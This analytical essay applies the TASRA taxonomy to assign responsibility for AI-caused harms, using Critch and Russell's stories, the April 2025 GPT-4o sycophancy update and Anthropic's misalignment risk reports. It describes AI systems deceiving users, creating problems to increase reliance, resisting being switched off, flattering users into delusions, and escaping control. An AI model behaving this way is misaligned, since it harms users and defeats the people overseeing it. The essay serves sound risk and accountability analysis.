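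Critch retells the Production Web with the roles changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep pace with the companies, and governments demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries loosen their rules or fall behind. The ending is the same each time because competitive pressure to produce acts as a control loop that corrects for whatever any one actor does. Making each AI system care about human survival would be one remedy. Critch thinks reducing the competitive pressure is also necessary, and that shutting down or aligning one company's system would not be enough.

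To apply the test, an analyst imagines the disaster without each party in turn. If no single removal changes the outcome, Type 1 is a good fit. It fits the Production Web story, where a company that refuses to automate loses its customers to the others. The story is weak evidence about the real world because Critch invented the outcomes.

The test can also give the wrong answer. In one version of the freight disaster, the managers ignored their testers because a competitor was about to launch. Suppose the competitor's agent would have jammed the same ports a month later. Removing the freight company then changes almost nothing, yet it is plainly the accountable party because it built and released the agent that did the damage. The test should therefore count only parties that took part, and leave out those that would otherwise have caused the same harm.

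The opposite error is to hold a party primarily accountable for a catastrophe just because its action helped trigger it. The flash crash might well not have happened that afternoon without Waddell & Reed's order, but this doesn't make a mutual fund company primarily accountable for the country's trading software. The market would have been fragile even without the order. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that any of millions of market actions that day could have set off the fall.

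Some cases have both an obvious culprit and an underlying process. In Critch's "Flash War", two countries build systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically, and one system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Critch accepts that the war is both an accident and the result of an agent-agnostic process, in this case the habit of deterring threats with threats. TASRA allows only one type per case, so the analyst has to decide whether to classify the war by the standoff or by the faulty system, which, unlike the standoff, has a maker.

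### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Political theorists studied diffuse responsibility long before anyone applied it to AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, and preferred to ask what each person caused and chose.

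Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that an individual may have caused the failure to take the usual precautions while drilling an oil well, even if no individual caused the environmental harm from the huge spill that followed. Executives can't always plead ignorance, since some faults are so common in organizations that a competent official should expect them. Someone investigating a Production Web could likewise ask which board gave up auditing its own software, instead of who destroyed the human economy. Thompson admits that looking for individual faults has limits, because even after everyone has taken their share of the blame, the disaster can still be out of proportion to anything those people did.

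Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a different problem, which can arise with a single manufacturer. We normally hold the operator responsible for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer responsible for one that doesn't. Matthias argues that a machine that keeps learning after its sale breaks this arrangement, because nobody has enough control over what it does. In one example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

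TASRA would not classify the elevator as Type 1, even if it caused societal-scale harm, because it has an identifiable maker and a party can be accountable without deserving blame. Matthias's gap is relevant later in the decision tree, where the maker's failure to predict the behavior would point to Type 2 or 3.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that such gaps exist. Matthias gives one reason for doubt in a footnote, where he says the elevator company might still be responsible for selling that kind of elevator without proper warnings. The company couldn't control what the machine learned, but it did control whether to sell it. On the problem of many hands, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that philosophers have been "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short when people act jointly, and attributes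 this mainly to their method.

### How close each party came to being decisive

A formula from computer science makes the removal test more precise. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted a measure of causal responsibility that comes in degrees. Take a party whose choice was among the causes of an outcome, and let *k* be the smallest number of other changes that would make its choice decisive. Its degree of responsibility is then

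1 / (*k* + 1)

A decisive party has *k* = 0 and a degree of 1. Anyone who was not a cause at all gets 0.

Their standard example is an election that someone wins 11–0. No single vote could have changed the winner, but if five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. For a vote of 1001–0, Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each voter 1/501.

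Now suppose 20 firms automate and any 10 are enough to cause the harm. A firm is decisive only if exactly 10 firms automate, including that one. Ten of the other 19 would have to hold back, so *k* is 10 and each firm's degree is 1/11. In general, if *n* firms automate and *m* are enough, each has a degree of 1/(*n* − *m* + 1).

| Case | *k* | Degree for each party | Sum of the degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
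| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 20 firms automate, 10 suffice | 10 | 1/11 | 20/11 |
| 20 firms automate, all 20 needed | 0 | 1 | 20 |

The sums show that these degrees are not shares of a fixed total. The last row also shows a flaw in the removal test. If all 20 firms are needed to cause the harm, removing any one of them prevents it, yet none stands out as primarily accountable, and Type 1 still fits. For question 1, comparing the parties' degrees is more informative than checking whether they are high or low.

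Suppose that 15 of the 20 firms bought their software from one supplier and could not have automated without it. If it takes 10 automated firms to cause the harm, removing the supplier leaves only five, so the supplier was decisive and has a degree of 1. That is a good reason to ask whether the supplier is the accountable party after all.

Using the formula still requires judgment. Halpern considers voters who control blocks of votes and can split them. A voter with one vote can have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 even if an ally has 1,000, because a single change, splitting the ally's block evenly, would make the one vote decisive. The degree measures how close a party was to being decisive rather than how much it contributed, and it depends on which changes the analyst allows.

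Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should expect to have, given what it knows. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with ten marksmen, only one of whom causes the death. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a firm thinks it equally likely that 10 or 20 firms will automate, its degree of blame is the average of 1 and 1/11, or 6/11. If all 20 automate, that is six times its actual degree of responsibility.

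### "Nobody is accountable" as an excuse

Any company that helped to cause a disaster would welcome the label "diffusion of responsibility". Each of the 20 firms could truthfully tell a court that the harm would have happened without its involvement, and 1/11 sounds small. Thompson warns that when many people are involved, those who bear some responsibility are less likely to notice it, and others are less likely to hold them responsible.

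A "no" to question 1 means only that no *single* group is primarily accountable. Each of 20 firms could still be fully answerable for what it did, just as two people who push a car off a cliff are each fully responsible. In Sarao's case, for example, a court could punish the spoofing without settling whether it caused the crash.

Accountability in principle may achieve little if no court or regulator can enforce it. In Critch's 2021 version of the Production Web, people can't bring a successful case against the companies because antitrust law is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Thompson proposes appointing named overseers in advance to watch the structure and change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. Critch and Russell want something similar on a larger scale, with one or more institutions that can see how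 the world's computing systems interact, since the individual companies may be unable even to notice the harm. Which parties should act is a separate question, and a later section covers experts' ratings on it.

Blaming one party too eagerly can also take the place of structural reform. According to UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'* (2016), Aldrich and colleagues worried that regulators would crack down on spoofing instead of restructuring the markets.

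### When AI systems build the next ones

In the Production Web, one company develops an "engineer-assistant" that can upgrade the management software. After enough upgrades, the software running a firm might contain little that a person wrote, which would make it harder to say who created it.

Accountability doesn't depend on who wrote the code, so the answer to question 1 would still be "yes" if a laboratory let AI write every line of its next model. The laboratory would still have chosen to train and release the model, and on Porter and colleagues' view, the AI could not take over any of the laboratory's duties.

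A single party's accountability becomes doubtful when several organizations helped create the system. Suppose one laboratory publishes a model that anyone can download, a second company turns it into a coding agent, and a third uses the agent to build the system that causes the disaster. If each contribution was necessary, all three have a degree of responsibility of 1, and the formula doesn't distinguish a creator among them. One workable rule is to choose the last unified group that could have stopped the final system and decided to let it run. Here that is the third company, so the case goes on to question 2. If the agents had passed the work among themselves across a dozen firms, with no one deciding to release the result, there would be no such group, and the case would be Type 1.

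## Deciding whether the creators foresaw the scale and the harm

Once an analyst has found an accountable party, the next two questions in the tree are about what that party predicted. Type 2 covers mistakes about how large the effect will be, and Type 3 covers mistakes about whether a large effect will be good. These mistakes leave different evidence. For example, a sales forecast shows how large an effect a company expected, but almost nothing about whether it expected harm.

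### A product that outgrew its test

Critch and Russell illustrate Type 2 with a story called the Indulging Advice Bot. Developers build a chatbot that helps people talk through the stresses in their lives. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost never regret talking to it, so the developers put a free version online. It goes viral, and more than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often advises them to "get some distance from their stressors", which makes some of them think of dropping out of college or quitting a job. Ordinarily the thought would pass, but whole groups of friends are getting the same advice, and when they find out that they are all tempted, they leave together. Public education suffers and unemployment rises.

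The trial results were accurate, but the developers had not recruited groups of friends, so the trial couldn't have shown the effect that did the damage, even with more testers of the same kind. In a simpler example from Critch and Russell, a bot persuades someone to spend their lunch break in Central Park. One person gets a relaxing walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people, the park is unbearable. The advice bot's developers were therefore wrong about the benefit as well as the scale. TASRA records only the error about scale, because the question about scale comes first.

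Scale matters even when users don't influence one another. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of harming nobody, but the same chatbot would harm 50,000 people if it had 500 million users.

Question 2 is harder to apply to creators who thought success was possible but unlikely. Suppose a startup's founders see a 2% chance of 100 million users and a 98% chance of 10,000. The most likely outcome is a minor product, but the average is about two million users. Critch and Russell ask whether the creators "expect" a major impact, and don't say whether that refers to the most likely outcome or the average. The most likely outcome is closer to the ordinary meaning of "expect", and on that reading a disaster would be Type 2. Question 3 is easier to apply here because it concerns risk, and a 2% chance of catastrophe can be a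 substantial risk.

OpenAI underestimated how widely ChatGPT would be used when it released it in 2022. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the release as a slapdash demonstration by a company unprepared to sell a consumer product to millions. By 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. OpenAI could hardly have underestimated its scale again, which matters for classifying what the company did that year.

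### A helper that made its users nervous

The Type 3 story is the Cynical Email Helper. A company with over a billion users adds a feature that drafts email replies and privately explains each draft to the user. When Julia invites a user to a party, the helper drafts an acceptance that asks to arrive an hour late. In its explanation, the helper reminds the user of earlier plans with Kevin and adds that there is no need to tell Julia, who might be jealous or offended.

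The company trains the helper on approval, counting each suggested message that someone sends as positive feedback. Users send more of them when the explanation makes them nervous, because they feel the helper is supporting them through a tricky situation. Training therefore produces more and more advice to keep secrets and worry about giving offense. It takes years for everyone to notice, and by then many people have become excessively distrustful. The company had measured how much people used the helper and wishes it had also asked how they felt about their email.

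A company that releases a feature to a billion people presumably expects a major effect, so the case passes question 2. It stops at question 3 because nobody at the company foresaw a substantial risk.

### One user, many users and everyone else

Critch and Russell analyze the story as a problem of *delegation*, in which people hand a task to an AI system. The terms for delegation come from ARCHES and give the number of human parties first and the number of AI systems second. The examples here extend the email story.

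| Term | Who delegates to what | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single/single | One person, or one institution that acts as a unit, to one AI system | A user relies on the email helper |
| Single/multi | One party to several systems | The user has separate assistants for email, travel and money |
| Multi/single | Several parties to one system | An office shares one helper |
| Multi/multi | Several parties to several systems | Julia and Kevin have helpers too, from rival companies |

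Ordinary AI alignment, getting one system to serve one user, is the single/single case. Critch and Russell describe three ways it can fail. If developers train a system entirely on user feedback, it can score well through *deception*, making users think it is more helpful than it is. If they reward engagement, it can score well through *racketeering*, creating new problems that make people rely on it more. The email helper does this when it makes ordinary messages frightening. The third failure is *self-preservation*. A system collects no more approval once users switch it off, so training can favor behavior that keeps them from switching it off, including deception and racketeering. A system might also change what its users want until they are content with what it does. Critch and Russell think some people would endorse such a change in their values and others would find it horrific.

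Solving all of this would not be enough to protect Julia if the user really does want to hide the plans with Kevin, because the helper would then serve its user perfectly at Julia's expense. Critch and Russell therefore want a model with at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society. Multi/single delegation adds another difficulty, because the people sharing a system may want different things from it.

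In multi/multi delegation, the systems can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party does better by looking after itself whatever the others do, but all are worse off than if they had cooperated. If Julia's helper also recommends secrecy, both users may be safer keeping things from each other, but their friendship suffers.

Critch and Krueger doubt that delegation to a powerful system would stay single/single for long. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system. The creators could sell copies for profit, and rivals would try to build their own. Critch and Krueger leave open whether people would coordinate well enough to cope. They mention the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to stop producing chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and the First World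 War, in which military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun.

Most product testing is single/single, since it measures whether each user is satisfied. Good results give a company reason to expect no harm to its customers, but much weaker reason to expect no harm to society. A company that sincerely expects no harm to society because of these results still belongs under Type 3.

### Evidence of what the creators expected

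An analyst can only infer what the creators expected from what they tested, wrote and said before the harm. Pre-release tests are the most direct evidence if they measured the harm in question. Managers who read a test result that revealed the danger will find it hard to claim they expected no risk. Good results are much weaker evidence, because a company that never tested for a harm will have no results predicting it.

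**Internal warnings** show that somebody foresaw a problem, but the analyst still has to find out who heard them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the OpenAI policy researcher Gretchen Krueger (not the coauthor of ARCHES) tested how the company's technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders in 2020, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." This is good evidence of what Krueger expected, but weaker evidence of what was expected by the managers who approved a particular update five years later, especially since other employees had argued at the time of Krueger's tests that adults should be free to do as they liked.

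**Published risk assessments** are useful evidence because the company can't deny having seen them. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes when users gave it unsafe input. This warning helps show that OpenAI expected some criminal misuse, but it has little bearing on whether the company expected a chatbot to flatter people into delusions.

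Forecasts can be even less specific. Florida also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". If such a general remark counted as expecting a substantial risk, the answer to question 3 would be "yes" for every product OpenAI has released, and none of its mistakes could be Type 3. This is another reason to name the harm before asking question 3.

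Like SB 53, lawsuits often depend on what a company should have foreseen. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight more states filed in October 2026. The complaints cite whistleblowers as a sign that the company should have known about its products' dangers. Managers who never opened a warning should have known about the danger but may not have expected it.

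### How hindsight changes the evidence

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Anyone applying TASRA to a real disaster already knows how it turned out, which makes old warnings look clearer than they were.

To judge how informative a warning was, an investigator also needs the complaints about releases that caused no trouble. Suppose a company's testers complain about 30 of its 40 releases, and one of those 30 goes badly wrong. That release's file will contain a warning that the managers ignored, but the complaint should have raised the managers' estimate of the chance of disaster only from 1 in 40 to 1 in 30.

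People who approved a harmful release can also misremember in the company's favor, since they have a motive to recall the warnings as vague. Documents written before the release are better evidence than either side's recollections.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that when a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

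Four days of flattery may not amount to society-scale harm, although OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. But those cases were not limited to this update, and at least one death came before it. The update is still a good practice case because OpenAI published an unusually full account of what it knew.

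#### How user feedback entered training

OpenAI trains a pretrained model further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's responses and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company initially assessed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

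An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever user feedback has more than a third of the weight, even though neither set of ratings has changed.

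#### What the tests showed and what OpenAI decided

The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results, and these users seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to return daily. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy.

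Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions, and it chose to launch because of positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

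Users began to complain right away. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI wrote afterward that the testers had been "hinting at something important", though hindsight may have helped it reach that judgment. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the preceding year, and its account doesn't include how often testers had said that the other updates felt off.

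#### Was it even a major effect?

It makes more sense to classify the updated GPT-4o as a whole than the update alone, since people were talking to the whole model. OpenAI knew that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and must have expected the model to have a major effect on society, so the answer to question 2 is "yes". OpenAI says it expected "a fairly subtle update", which would make the answer "no" and the case Type 2 if the update were classified alone. But classifying updates separately would let any company release a dangerous product in small steps, expect little of each step, and never reach question 3, which is about risk.

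#### Type 3 or Type 4

The case for Type 3 is that OpenAI expected the update to improve its product and had test results to support this. Its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy. A company that has forbidden a behavior and seen good test results can sincerely believe the behavior is under control. According to OpenAI, testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company also withdrew the update within days, which suggests the complaints surprised it.

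Type 4 covers harm that the creators anticipated and allowed. An analyst can start with OpenAI's admission that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to test sets that anyone could have used. In the fall of 2024, researchers from OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

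Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe the warnings in more detail. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the new version had seemed off to the team because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests or never reached the people who approved the launch. Even if it did reach them, they may have expected nothing worse than an irritating chatbot. Florida's complaint doesn't resolve these questions, because its allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week concerns the original release of GPT-4o in 2024.

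On the public evidence, Type 3 fits the April release better, since nothing shows that the people who approved the update expected serious harm. OpenAI's conduct in the following weeks is harder to excuse. It went back to its March version, which was among the recent updates Altman had just called "too sycophant-y and annoying". On May 2 the company acknowledged that sycophancy could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. If the March version harmed people after that, OpenAI could no longer say it hadn't known of the danger, and Type 4 becomes much more plausible.

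The April release's classification depends on what the people who approved it believed the flattery would do to users. The case would be Type 4 if a message from before April 25 warned them that the model would encourage delusions or reckless decisions, and a reply showed that they took the danger seriously and launched anyway. If they had heard only that the model was too effusive, it stays Type 3. The records may still become public. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, in an investigation that covers sycophancy.

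## Telling willful indifference from an honest mistake

Type 4 (willful indifference) differs from Type 3 only in whether the creators expected a substantial risk (question 3). The freight managers who ignored their testers belong under Type 4, but so does a company that spent years trying to make its product safe if it still expected a substantial risk on release.

Critch and Russell illustrate willful indifference with a story called Harmful A/B Testing. A company called X-corp runs an automated system that keeps trying new settings to expand the company's user base. The system learns to make users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve, which brings in more users and a lot of money. Some employees complain that nobody is adequately checking whether the changes benefit users, but there never seems to be a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One employee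 gets an outside nonprofit to audit the company. The testing system is too opaque for the auditors to find conclusive evidence, and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp keeps growing and harming its users.

X-corp's system learned to cause harm without anyone designing it to, much as the email helper learned to make people nervous. The difference is that X-corp's managers had a warning, though it's less clear that they believed it. The employees complained about missing checks, not about a harm they had found. If the managers sincerely thought the audit had cleared the company, they no longer expected a substantial risk, and the later harm looks like Type 3. The story is a good example of Type 4 only if they suspected that the employees were right.

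Critch and Russell also describe the type in two ways that don't quite match. The question in the tree is whether the creators expect a substantial risk, while the main text discusses creators who are "unconcerned" about moral consequences. A company can expect a risk and worry about it. Since the question determines the type, "willful indifference" can include people who aren't indifferent.

A case can also become Type 4 gradually. Critch and Russell point out that employees may detect a Type 2 or Type 3 problem but find it hard to change anything while the company is making money, unless outsiders might expose the problem or intervene. Critch and Russell want companies with many users to record how their products affect people's well-being. They also want AI systems whose decisions people can understand, so that indifferent creators have fewer chances to "look the other way".

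### The criminal-law ladder

Criminal law distinguishes more degrees of fault than TASRA does. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, lists four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that, under the section, legislatures should use only these four terms and drop those with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously". According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the culpability provisions are the part of the Code that has most influenced American criminal law.

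The table matches the four states to TASRA's types, assuming that a single party is accountable and that the harm is to society.

| Mental state | What it means for a harmful result | TASRA type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious aim | 5 or 6 |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of causing it | 4 |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave | 4 |
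| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't, a gross departure from reasonable care | 2 or 3 |
| None of these | For example, the person had no reason to expect the result | 2 or 3 |

Type 4 therefore includes both a company that is certain its product will make people ill and one that sees a 5% chance of it. Types 2 and 3 include both careless and unlucky creators, because the tree sorts cases by what the creators expected, regardless of what they should have expected. For example, the freight managers who thought their agent was safe might have paid three outside teams to test it, none of which found a problem, or they might have skipped testing to save $40,000. If they were equally sincere either way, both cases are Type 3, so an "honest mistake" in TASRA can be an unreasonable one.

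Under the Code, a risk must also be unjustifiable for taking it to be reckless. A surgeon isn't reckless, for example, if she performs an operation that she knows has a 10% chance of killing the patient, when the patient has agreed to it and would almost certainly die of the disease otherwise. TASRA has no question about justification, so it would put a developer in a similar position under Type 4.

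### Krueger's objection to "accident" and "misuse"

David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, thinks recklessness is what we should expect from AI developers. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short post from January of that year, argued that the usual pair of terms leaves it out. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad.)

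Krueger expects companies to deploy AI irresponsibly, without properly accounting for the harm to everyone else, which the post describes as the default for any such technology without regulation. Calling the result an accident absolves the developers, because it makes an obvious risk they didn't take seriously sound unpredictable. Krueger doesn't accept good intentions or a failure to predict the particular malfunction as an excuse. Krueger also rejects "misuse", because it suggests villains whose technology did exactly what they wanted. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

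Krueger's argument applies to the Uber test car. The engineers who turned off its emergency brake presumably had some idea this could make the car less safe, but they may have told themselves it would make little difference, or that they had no choice because their jobs were at stake.

Those two rationalizations fall at different levels of legal culpability. Engineers who really believed that disabling the brake made little difference were not aware of a substantial risk, so they were at most negligent. Engineers who thought they had no choice were aware of the risk and accepted it under pressure, which is closer to recklessness. In a disaster on TASRA's scale, the first belief would point to Type 3 and the second to Type 4, so people who talked themselves out of a worry would get the milder label.

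TASRA partly answers Krueger's complaint, because it has a category between intentional harm and honest error, which "accident" and "misuse" don't provide. But Krueger says that the developers "should have known better" and that some almost certainly did know, and only those who knew belong under Type 4. Krueger also calls most AI existential risk "structural", comparing it to climate change. If many reckless companies together caused a disaster and none was primarily accountable, TASRA would classify it as Type 1, which doesn't take recklessness into account.

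### What Krueger's critics said

Several AI safety researchers replied under the post. John Wentworth associated "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on misuse and misalignment, similarly noted that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural," by contrast, sounded to him as if no specific person or organization had been in the wrong.

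Krueger called this a good point, but worried that avoiding the term "structural" would lead people to think developers just needed to be more careful, when their incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

Wentworth and Shah are right that people get blamed for accidents. Steven Byrnes gave the example of someone who, on a dare, drives for 20 seconds with their eyes closed and "accidentally" crashes into an IKEA. But usage varies. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, said that road safety specialists were abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. TASRA avoids this dispute by focusing on expectations and leaving others to assign blame.

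Byrnes mainly argued that the useful distinction is between an AI doing what its designers specifically intended and an AI doing things they never wanted. If behavior the designers never wanted led to a bad outcome, he would call it an accident, however grossly reckless they were. He found this distinction especially useful with newcomers, who often assume that a warning about AI killing everyone must be about somebody using it to kill everyone.

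Technical researchers have good reason to prefer this distinction. If a system did something nobody wanted, somebody needs to find out why, and the answer may be the same whether its makers were reckless or unlucky. But X-corp doesn't fit the distinction well. Its system attracted users, as the company built it to do, and the harm was a side effect that nobody had specifically asked for. Krueger insisted that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse don't cover all the possibilities.

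Rob Bensinger's objection applies more directly to TASRA. When another commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness", he predicted that machine learning researchers would notice that they didn't *feel* reckless at work and conclude that the warning wasn't about them. He also expected the term to start arguments about developers' psychology and draw attention away from the AI's properties. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

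The first part of this objection can be answered. Recklessness in the Code depends on being aware of a risk and disregarding it, and question 3 also depends on what the creators expected. A manager who wrote "maybe a 5% chance this goes badly wrong" and approved the release that afternoon was aware of the risk, however conscientious they felt. The second part is harder to answer. An analyst could establish what every manager at X-corp believed and still not know how the testing system learned to set users against one another, or how to stop it.

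### The developer that tries to be careful

Suppose a laboratory estimates that its next model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. It works on the problem for a year, cuts the chance to 4%, publishes its evidence and releases the model. A 4% chance is surely a substantial risk, so the answer to question 3 is "yes". The laboratory doesn't want to harm anyone, so the answer to question 4 is "no". If the model then causes the kind of catastrophe the laboratory expected, that catastrophe is Type 4. It would also be Type 4 if a second laboratory started at 10% and released its model without trying to reduce the risk.

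Effort therefore counts in TASRA only if it brings the expected risk below "substantial", a threshold that Critch and Russell don't define. "Willful indifference" describes the second laboratory well but is an odd label for the first.

The leading AI companies resemble the first laboratory in at least one respect: their chief executives have said publicly that they expect serious risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) collects some of their statements. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25%. That May, both men and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed an open letter stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Häggström concludes that ignorance of the danger cannot explain these leaders' conduct.

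That seems right for AI development in general, but it doesn't show what the same people expected of any particular product, just as Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world couldn't settle the type of every later OpenAI release. A statement about one model is better evidence about that model, and Anthropic publishes such statements.

### One model or the whole enterprise

Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment several times. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models deployed as of that summer acting autonomously in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) also rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low", though higher than for earlier models. In August the rating rose to "low". According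 to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents and did not plan to release a stronger internal model, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

It is hard to say whether "low" means "not substantial". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its August rating on qualitative claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment the company hasn't detected is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If, for illustration, "very unlikely" means 2% and mitigation fails 40% of the time, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 0.8%. The models might still lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, which would lower the figure, but many people would call even a 0.8% chance of a global catastrophe substantial.

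Outside reviewers agreed with the rating more than with the reasons for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess in October was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had a veto over the review but redacted nothing.

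If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, the reassurance will not last once the company builds more capable ones. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research.

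In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Someone who holds both views would answer question 3 differently depending on the unit.

| Unit | Evidence of what the creators expected | Type if AI escaped control and caused a catastrophe |
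| --- | --- | --- |
| One Anthropic model from July 2026 | A risk rating of "low" | Type 3 if "low" means no substantial risk, otherwise Type 4 |
| Anthropic's whole effort to build ever stronger models | Amodei's 10% to 25% in 2023, for the risk from AI in general | Type 4 |
| The whole AI industry | Many companies with different expectations | Type 1 |

Small risks also add up. Häggström warns against accepting a 2% risk of extinction for one release and then again for each later one. If the releases are independent, the chance of catastrophe passes 50% at the 35th. Even at 0.5% each, 40 releases carry a combined risk of about 18%. A company could sincerely answer "no" to question 3 before every release and still have to answer "yes" for the series as a whole.

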